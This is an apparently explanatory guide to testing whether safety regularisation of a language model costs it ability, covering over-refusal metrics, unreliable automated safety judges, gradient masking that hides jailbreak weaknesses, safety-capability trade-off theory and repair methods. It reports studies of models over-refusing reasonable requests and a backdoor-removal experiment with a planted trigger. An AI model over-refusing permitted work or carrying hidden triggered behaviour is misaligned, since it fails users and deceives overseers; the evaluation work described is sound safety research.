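H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

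Suppose the plain model refuses 55% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, while the regularised model refuses 60% and 10%. Then d′ falls from 1.77 to 1.53, meaning the regularised model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests less well, and c falls from 0.76 to 0.51, meaning it refuses more readily. With the same 60% refusal rate on harmful requests, its d′ would have improved only if it had refused less than about 6.5% of harmless ones. The calculation counts an incoherent response as a failure to refuse, so the developer should report the rate of incoherence alongside d′ and c.

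General benchmarks can't replace an over-refusal test. In *When helpfulness backfires*, researchers fine-tuned two models to reject illogical medical requests and found negligible losses on ten benchmarks. But when given 20 reasonable requests, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. Both rejected more requests than before fine-tuning.

*AdvChain* (2025) is a better example for a report to follow, because it gives over-refusal rates as well as maths and coding scores. The method trains reasoning models on examples of recovering from unsafe or overcautious reasoning. The trained models refused fewer harmless prompts than models with conventional safety training. Five of their six maths and coding scores fell, by 0.6 to 2.0 points, and the sixth rose by 0.6. Scores on LiveCodeBench, the coding test, fell by 1.1 points for one model and 0.6 for the other, so any loss of coding ability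 was small.

### Checking coherence and the judge

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of a fine-tuned model's responses whenever researchers measure its safety. Perplexity measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to another language model, and it is usually high for gibberish. They scored the responses with GPT-2, a small, old model. A response that repeats the same phrase can also have low perplexity, so a low score doesn't prove quality, and the developer should also read a sample.

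Ordinary safety prompts may not suit a model that has to answer in a fixed format. The same researchers suggest rewriting the prompts in that format, for instance as multiple-choice questions. This would fairly test whether a model trained on ARC chooses the harmful option.

Automated judges need checking too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels, covering four models and five ways of eliciting harmful answers. The judges did only slightly better than chance on a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses. One judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests, and 58% of the time on responses from a larger Gemma model.

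Those figures probably make judges look worse than they are in everyday use. The researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that are easy to classify. But the flagged responses are the ones that make up an attack success rate, and people judged only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper gives these counts but attaches the percentages the wrong way round.)

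To correct for such errors, the researchers multiply the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. That leaves out harmful responses the judge missed, which a developer can add by also checking a sample of unflagged ones:

corrected rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × miss rate

Suppose a judge flags 40% of the plain model's responses and 20% of the regularised model's. A hand check finds that 90% of the plain model's flagged responses are harmful, but only 60% of the regularised model's, because the judge flagged some gibberish as harmful. For both models, 5% of the unflagged responses are harmful. The corrected rates are 39% and 16%, so the improvement is 23 percentage points rather than the 20 measured by the judge. Using the same precision for both models would have hidden this difference.

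Checking 100 flagged responses from each model is enough to reveal a large problem, though a precision estimate of 60% would have a standard error of about 5 points. The checkers shouldn't know which model wrote each response. They should also sample each kind of harm separately, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit content such as violence.

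Adding more judges is a weak substitute for reading the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that, for several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Changing the judge's instructions may not help much either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found they were unlikely to change their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with the one they had learned.

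A judge's errors matter more when an attack makes repeated attempts, because researchers often count the attack as successful if the judge flags any one response. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 independent attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the most attempts had the highest success rate before correcting for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

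### When gradient-based attacks stop working

An input-gradient penalty causes a further problem because it acts on the gradients that some attacks use. These attacks calculate how small changes to the prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer, then follow the most promising direction. If the penalty makes the gradient tiny around ordinary prompts, the attack has little to follow, even though a prompt that draws out a harmful answer may still exist a little further away.

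This is called gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that it gives a false sense of robustness, since the model is often still vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. It seems that gradient masking could easily occur in language models, because a network can be flat at real tokens and steep between them. A small gradient at one token then reveals little about the effect of replacing that token with another.

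The penalty doesn't necessarily cause masking. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) notes that researchers had found masked gradients in several earlier defences based on the idea that gradients should be small, but argues that input-gradient penalties avoid the problem. It supports this for image classifiers with experiments and mathematical bounds on how far an attack can succeed. Those bounds are for attacks that make many small changes to an image's pixels, so they don't apply to an attacker who rewrites a whole sentence.

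A developer should therefore include attacks that work without the model's gradients, such as prompts written by people, prompts that another language model rewrites after each failure, and prompts that worked on the plain model. Attacks that use gradients should normally do better, because they have more information. If attack success falls from 40% to 10% on gradient-based tests but stays at 38% when another model rewrites the prompts, the penalty has probably hidden the weakness from the gradient-based tests. It is also a warning sign if prompts found using the plain model work better on the regularised model than prompts found using the regularised model itself.

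A parameter-gradient penalty on harmful text could cause a similar problem for tests that fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Smaller gradients slow the attack, but an attacker may be able to compensate with a higher learning rate or more steps, so the developer should test several learning rates and step counts.

### Whether safety and ability must conflict

If every gain in robustness reduced ability, there would be less reason to look for a penalty strength that avoids the loss. In an encouraging early result on images, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported that an input-gradient penalty made classifiers at least as robust as adversarial training did. In the later ImageNet experiments, each method lowered ordinary accuracy by six or seven points. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language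 Models* (2024) still described the trade-offs between safety and performance in language models as poorly understood.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, worked out a theory for a related case, in which somebody fine-tunes an already safe model on a new task. To keep the model safe, they add its loss on a set of safety examples to the task loss, with strength λ. They define the capability gap as the model's loss on the task minus the lowest loss possible, and prove that

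capability gap ≤ λ × Σ D(x) × KL(x)

The sum covers only prompts that appear in both the safety data and the task data. D(x) is the share of the safety data made up by prompt x, and KL(x) is the divergence between the two datasets' answers to x. If 10% of the safety data consists of prompts that are also in the task data, their average KL divergence is 2, and λ is 0.5, then the capability gap is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, in the same units as the training loss. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero for any λ, so the safety examples cause no capability gap.

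The other half of the theory addresses how safe the model stays, by bounding how far its loss on the original safety data can be above the lowest possible loss. One part of the bound shrinks as λ grows, but the other parts depend on how well the safety examples match the original safety training, so a larger λ can't make up for unsuitable examples.

These results don't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, despite the word "fundamental" in the title, because they set upper limits on the losses and such a proof would require a lower limit. The zero bound is also optimistic, because its proof requires a single set of weights that gives ideal task answers to task prompts and ideal safety answers to all other prompts. Real models use the same weights for many purposes. Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found that the directions in weight space that strengthened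 safe behaviour in five models also strengthened useful behaviour. Safety training could therefore damage performance on a task even if the two share no prompts.

Chen and colleagues also analyse a limit on how far the weights can move from those of the safe model. The possible loss of safety is the distance moved times the sensitivity of the safety loss to the weights. A model in a flat region of the safety loss could therefore learn more of a new task for the same risk, which is an argument for parameter-gradient penalties. They also derive a minimum improvement on the new task, but the proof works only if the limit leaves room for a full gradient step. The printed theorem omits that condition, so it guarantees an improvement even when the weights can hardly move.

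Their experiments fit the theory but don't test refusals. They first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions, which stood in for safety data. They then fine-tuned it on other datasets with λ between 0.1 and 0.9, and measured losses rather than benchmark scores or attack success. The capability gap was smallest for code, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's, and larger for Alpaca, whose prompts are similar. Limiting how far the weights moved kept the safety gap small but reduced capability more than adding safety examples did.

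Results from other kinds of training suggest that at least some of the conflict is avoidable. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the safety lost in ordinary fine-tuning to poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal statement itself, refused fewer harmless prompts and showed no consistent increase in harmful compliance on four further safety benchmarks.

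Vishnubhotla and colleagues got mixed results with SafeLoRA. On GSM8K, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Qwen-3-8B scored 81.58%, against 76.80% with ordinary LoRA, and gave slightly fewer harmful answers. When they trained the same model on science questions with written reasoning, the safest SafeLoRA version was almost ten points less accurate than the ordinary LoRA version and slightly more harmful.

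A conflict seems hardest to avoid where similar inputs need different outputs. In Chen and colleagues' theory, these are prompts for which the safety data and the task data support different answers. For an input-gradient penalty, they are pairs of prompts that differ by one token but need different responses. A question about killing a frozen computer program is worded much like one about killing a person, so a model that becomes less sensitive to wording may start to treat them alike. Harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones are therefore a good way to check whether a penalty has done damage, even if the model's MMLU score hasn't changed.

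### Reading the results together

The table compares the regularised model with the plain one, using responses that people have checked. A real model may fit more than one row.

| Harmful requests | Harmless prompts and benchmarks | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals replace harmful answers, including in tests without gradients | Over-refusal and benchmark scores hold steady | A real gain in robustness |
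| Refusals replace harmful answers | Over-refusal rises, and most of the lost benchmark questions are refusals | A more cautious model whose abilities may be intact |
| Incoherent or unusable answers replace harmful ones | Coherence and benchmark scores also fall | A general loss of ability |
| Incoherent answers replace harmful ones | Coherence and benchmark scores hold steady | An effect confined to harmful requests, perhaps a deliberate one |
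| Attack success falls no further than in a weakened plain model with the same benchmark score | Benchmark scores fall | No evidence of robustness beyond weakness |
| Attack success falls only in gradient-based tests | Benchmark scores hold steady | Probably masked gradients |
| The judge reports more harm, but people find that the flagged answers are mostly incoherent | Coherence falls | A loss of ability that the judge mistook for a loss of safety |
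| Attack success barely changes | Benchmark scores fall | A cost with no safety benefit |

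## Finding the cause of a confirmed loss and testing a remedy

Once a test has confirmed that a regularised model lost ability, the developer can look for the cause. It makes sense to read the saved answers first, since this needs no further computation, then try different prompts, and only then start new training runs.

### Reading the lost questions

In another invented example, the plain model solves 600 of 1,000 maths problems and the regularised model solves 540. It fails 100 problems that the plain model solves, and solves 40 that the plain model fails. The developer reads both models' answers to these 140 problems and sorts the failures by cause.

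| Reason for the failure | Lost | Gained | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer cut off at the token limit | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Right answer in a format the marker couldn't read | 22 | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong reasoning or calculation | 45 | 25 | 20 |

Wrong reasoning accounts for a third of the net loss, but a developer who sorted only the lost answers would have estimated its share at 45%.

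The next step for cut-off answers is to rerun both models with a higher token limit. If the regularised model then finishes and gets the answers right, it can still solve the problems but needs more tokens. If it keeps repeating itself without finishing, the lower score reflects a real loss of ability.

Long answers can also be a sign that training stopped too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on 20,480 maths solutions with long chains of thought. Answer length rose sharply early in training and then fell, and scores tended to be lowest when answers were longest. A penalty that slows learning could leave the regularised model in that early stage after the plain model has passed it.

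When the scorer cannot extract an answer, the developer can apply a more lenient extraction rule to the saved text. Fine-tuning can improve a model's reasoning while making its formatting worse, or the reverse. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning raised maths correctness from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the format constraints. A scorer that required both a correct answer and the correct format could record a loss even though the model had become better at maths.

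### Whether the ability is hidden or gone

The developer should then test both models with a few worked examples in the prompt, because examples help most models to some extent. Suppose they raise the plain model from 60% to 62% and the regularised model from 54% to 61%. The gap has shrunk from six points to one, so the regularised model still has most of the missing ability, but ordinary prompts don't bring it out. If both models gain two points, the gap is still six points, and it becomes more likely that the regularised model has really lost the ability.

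Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a single accuracy score can't separate these cases. They trained a small model on invented biographies and then on new ones only. Its recall of one set of old facts collapsed, then partly recovered without further training on them, so the facts must have survived the collapse. Recall then slowly declined.

More evidence comes from *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The researchers fine-tuned models on another model's answers to general chat prompts, then ran 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but some models got much worse at MATH-500 and olympiad problems. The researchers think the training forced the models into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which is close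 to Xie and colleagues' explanation of the safety tax. They tested this in several ways that a developer could copy:

- They started the model's answer with text from the model as it was before training. This helped fine-tuned Qwen models much faster than it helped Llama models given the same openings, so the openings weren't simply giving away the solutions.
- They allowed up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem. The gap between the trained and untrained models narrowed but did not close, so a few problems may have become truly harder for the trained model.
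- They trained the model briefly on its own earlier answers to unrelated chat prompts, which usually restored its performance quickly.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes another test. The researchers took a model whose accuracy on an old task had fallen from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, retrained it on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. If the two halves contain unrelated facts, a high score means the model still had the knowledge before the retraining. The test is less conclusive for maths, because practising on one half can teach skills that the other half needs.

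A hidden ability is still a loss for users who don't write worked examples into their prompts, but it should be cheaper to restore.

### Which training choice caused it

If some of the loss remains, the developer can compare the runs at different penalty strengths.

| Pattern | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The loss grows steadily with penalty strength | The penalty itself |
| There is no loss at low strengths, then a sudden one | Unstable training, which a lower learning rate or a delayed penalty may fix |
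| The loss is about the same at every strength, even the weakest | Another difference between the runs, such as the learning rate, or a bug |
| The plain and regularised models both score below the original | The data or the training schedule |

The learning rate is the next thing to check because it has caused large, avoidable losses. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. Compared with the settings that gave the best tool score, using a lower learning rate and a smaller batch reduced that score by 1.03 points but raised the score on a suite of earlier abilities by 9.27 points, averaged over three seeds. The tool test has only 97 questions, so the drop was about one question. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, also found that a lower learning rate greatly reduced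 general losses while gains on the new task stayed comparable. None of the methods they tried removed the trade-off completely.

To check the number of steps, the developer can score checkpoints saved during training. If the score dips and then climbs, the developer can try training for longer, and if it climbs and then falls, stopping earlier. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through the data, its IFEval score fell below its starting 64.2%, but after eight passes it had reached 68.9%. Longer training doesn't always restore the score, though. InternLM2.5-20B, another base model, still scored 46.9% after eight passes, down from 51.1%. Training for 16 passes at double the learning rate, with no decay, lowered scores broadly, including in maths, and answers became longer again. Short refusals are much easier to learn than long chains of thought, so safety training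 may not cause the same early dip.

The training data is the most likely cause if the plain model also gets worse and no learning rate or checkpoint fixes the decline. Ren and colleagues compared two sets of maths solutions without long reasoning, one checked for correctness and one of lower quality.

| Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
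| Checked solutions | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Lower-quality solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% |

The lower-quality data nearly halved the coding score and even made the model worse at maths. No change to the penalty would fix a problem like this, so the developer would have to replace the examples or have the model restate them in its own words.

### When bad settings look like a trade-off

Safety and ability conflict unavoidably only if no setting can improve one without harming the other, and a single badly tuned run can't show that. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, someone who saw only the run with the best tool score could have concluded that learning to use tools lowers general ability by nine points.

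In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found that poor training settings caused much of the safety loss they saw after fine-tuning a model on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and counted a response to a harmful prompt as unsafe if it contained no standard refusal phrase. Improving the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation (adding up gradients over several batches before each update) and number of passes through the data cut unsafe responses from 15.96% to 4.62%, while the model's MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of ten.

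However, the better-tuned model's score on harmless prompts from a jailbreak test fell from 80.48 to 74.76, and Qwen and Phi models lost 8.6 and 5.2 points. Some of the safety gain may therefore have come from extra caution. Keeping a running average of the weights during training did better on Llama, with 2.70% unsafe responses and a score of 80.00 on the harmless prompts, though its MT-Bench score fell to 4.33.

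Kim and colleagues measured lost safety, so their result doesn't show that better settings would restore lost maths or coding ability. But it gives developers a reason to tune the settings before accepting a loss of ability in exchange for safety. The two teams also disagree about batch size. Kim and colleagues blame small batches combined with high learning rates, whereas Joshi and colleagues preserved more ability by lowering both batch size and learning rate. The two settings interact, so the developer should tune them together.

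Joshi and colleagues suggest considering only settings that keep the loss of earlier abilities below a fixed limit, and choosing the one with the largest gain on the new task. For a regularised model, this would mean choosing the run with the lowest attack success rate among those within the acceptable-loss margin.

### Removing part of the safety update

If tuning isn't enough, the developer can change the update itself. The method of Sun and colleagues, orthogonal gradient projection, tries to keep the update at right angles to the gradients of selected abilities, so that their losses barely change:

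1. Collect a small dataset for each ability to protect. Sun and colleagues used one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and found that 100 to 200 examples of each were enough.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch from each dataset.
3. Convert these gradients into directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, dropping any that are nearly duplicates.
4. At each training step, compute the safety gradient and subtract its component along each protected direction.
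5. Update the weights with what remains.
6. Recompute the protected directions regularly, because they change as the weights move. Sun and colleagues did this every 30 steps in supervised training and every 5 in preference training.

Suppose a model has two weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0). The gradient's component along that direction is 3, so subtracting it leaves (0, 4), and the update now has no first-order effect on the protected loss. The method subtracts this component even when it would have improved the protected ability. If an optimiser such as Adam then rescales the steps, the update may no longer be exactly at right angles to the protected direction.

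The table shows results for supervised training followed by preference training. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, AdvGLUE contains language tasks with deliberately misleading wording, and StrongReject and WildChat serve here as safety tests. Higher scores are better throughout.

| | IFEval | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA | AdvGLUE | StrongReject | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 64.33 | 73.50 | 34.18 | 3.33 | 77.55 | 44.83 | 16.00 |
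| Ordinary safety training | 51.94 | 72.14 | 30.98 | 0.53 | 66.92 | 95.53 | 65.80 |
| With projection | 63.96 | 70.64 | 31.31 | 3.03 | 72.35 | 97.14 | 63.60 |
| Llama3.1-8B, original | 67.28 | 71.07 | 22.90 | 1.90 | 46.30 | 56.59 | 15.80 |
| Ordinary safety training | 43.25 | 69.00 | 26.94 | 0.28 | 34.51 | 99.87 | 59.40 |
| With projection | 57.67 | 70.00 | 27.95 | 3.28 | 43.73 | 94.48 | 45.80 |

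On Qwen, projection recovered almost all of the 12.4 points lost on IFEval, but MMLU fell a further 1.5 points. On Llama, it recovered about 60% of the IFEval loss, but safety on WildChat fell by 13.6 points, so weaker safety training may explain some of the recovery.

Qwen's "average gain" rose from 33.98% to 42.74%, but this figure averages relative changes over ten benchmarks. SimpleQA rose by only 2.5 points, but because the original model's score was very low, that is a 75% relative increase and accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. The IFEval result is much better evidence that the method works.

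The choice of protected data also matters. In preference training alone, the SimpleQA score was 1.94% with only helpfulness protected and 3.17% with only truthfulness protected. A developer whose model lost maths ability would therefore want a maths dataset in step 1. Projection lengthened supervised training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. None of these runs used a gradient penalty. If a run did use one, the natural choice would be to project the combined gradient, since projecting only the safety part would let the penalty move the weights along the protected directions.

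### Methods that protect safety instead

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, also project gradients, but they protect safety while a customer trains the model on a new task. They compute a task gradient and a safety gradient, and change the task gradient only when the two conflict, meaning that their product is negative:

new task gradient = task gradient − [(task gradient · safety gradient) / ‖safety gradient‖²] × safety gradient

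The method then adds the safety gradient, which comes from a KL penalty towards the original model on 100 safety examples. On Gemma-3-4B, with 5% to 25% harmful examples mixed into a sentiment task, the average share of harmful responses was 4.02%, compared with 49.36% for ordinary fine-tuning. Task accuracy was 93.71%, compared with 94.29%. The model could therefore still learn the customer's task, but these results don't measure changes in its maths or coding.

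In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a little alignment data to stop bad behaviour from spreading. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to keep it well behaved on other subjects. Simply mixing in the examples didn't help. A KL penalty on the examples and a form of preference training worked better than more elaborate methods, but there was still a trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere.

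In a second experiment, Gemma-2b-it learned to find greatest common divisors from data in which every answer a user proposed was correct, and it began to agree with wrong answers too. Gradient projection gave the best result and the KL penalty was also promising, but the intervals across six seeds were wide. Good behaviour on one subject often did not carry over to another, so the protected examples need to resemble the situations where that behaviour matters.

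A developer with a regularised model could apply a KL penalty to general text to protect the model's ability. These experiments support this only indirectly, because they protected behaviour rather than benchmark scores.

### Training on the model's own answers

When an ability seems hidden, a little training on the model's own earlier answers may bring it back. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, tested this on a safety problem. One team planted a bad behaviour in Qwen3-30B-A3B that appeared only in response to a secret trigger. A second team, which never trained on the trigger, tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning the model on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to general chat prompts. This often damaged the model's ability as well. The researchers then added "reminder training", a few steps on answers Qwen had written before the second team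 fine-tuned it.

The researchers repeated this with 15 pairs of triggers and behaviours. They measured how often the trigger still worked and compared the MATH-500 score with that of the model before removal. Reminder training gave a better balance between removing the trigger and keeping the MATH-500 score than training on Llama's answers alone. In the runs with suitable checkpoints, both safety and ability seemed to peak after 10 steps, or 320 examples. The researchers measured only every 10 steps, so fewer examples might be enough. Training on an equal mix of the two models' answers, with a special tag to tell them apart, did worse than using only Llama's.

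Training on the model's old answers could bring back its old behaviour. The researchers warn that this could happen even when the answers look harmless, and they didn't test answers with deliberately planted hidden signals. For a regularised model, a developer would naturally use the original model's answers to harmless prompts, but can't assume that the gain in robustness would survive. For example, the extra training steps could move the weights out of the flat region that they had reached under a parameter-gradient penalty.

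### Testing the remedy on fresh questions

A remedy chosen for its benchmark score will usually look better than it is. Suppose six remedies do nothing, and each measured change has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the six will show a gain of about 1.3 points on average. The developer should therefore choose the remedy on one set of questions and measure it once on another. Joshi and colleagues did this for every benchmark except the tool test, which was too small to split. The reminder-training post acknowledges a similar bias in its curves, which use the best checkpoints. The second team couldn't have identified those checkpoints without knowing the trigger.

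The developer also has to repeat the robustness tests, since the remedy produced new weights. A remedy that restores ability by weakening the safety training can look like a success if the developer checks only benchmarks. Better reasoning can also bring risks. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, models trained on long chains of thought became less safe, and their reasoning sometimes justified answering harmful requests "for educational purposes".

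Sun and colleagues reran an attack after applying their remedy. After supervised training, it succeeded against 26% of requests with projection and 32% without it. After preference training, the rates were 24% with projection and 54% without it. But this attack searches for prompts by optimisation, and the researchers call for broader tests. After applying a remedy for a gradient penalty, the developer should repeat every attack from the original check, including those that don't use gradients.

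### What to put in the report

A report of the check should let another developer repeat it and reach their own verdict. It should include:

- **Models.** Exact versions of the original, plain and regularised models, and of any repaired model, with the training data for each.
- **Training settings.** The penalty's full formula, including any factor of one half, its strength, the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and every value tried during tuning.
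- **Test settings.** The harness, prompts, extraction rule, decoding settings, token limit, precision and hardware, with any questions removed and the reasons.
- **Results for each benchmark.** Scores for all the models, differences with intervals, and the numbers of lost and gained answers.
- **Seeds.** The score for each seed as well as the average.
- **The acceptable-loss margin.** Its size, the reason for it and the date when the developer fixed it.
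- **Refusals and other failures.** Counts of refused, incoherent, cut-off and unreadable answers, along with over-refusal on harmless prompts.
- **Robustness.** Attack success before and after any remedy, with the results of checking the judge by hand.
- **Failed runs.** Runs that crashed or diverged, and remedies that didn't work.

For the invented benchmark of 2,000 questions, one row of the results would look like this:

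| Original | Plain | Regularised | Drop from the penalty, 95% interval | Lost / gained | Margin | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.0% | 68.5% | 67.0% | 1.5 points, 0.15 to 2.85 | 110 / 80 | 2.0 points | 2.6 points | Not acceptable on this evidence |

Failed runs have no final score, so they are easy to leave out of an average. If one regularised run in four collapses and none of the unregularised runs do, averaging only the runs with final scores hides what may be the penalty's most harmful effect.
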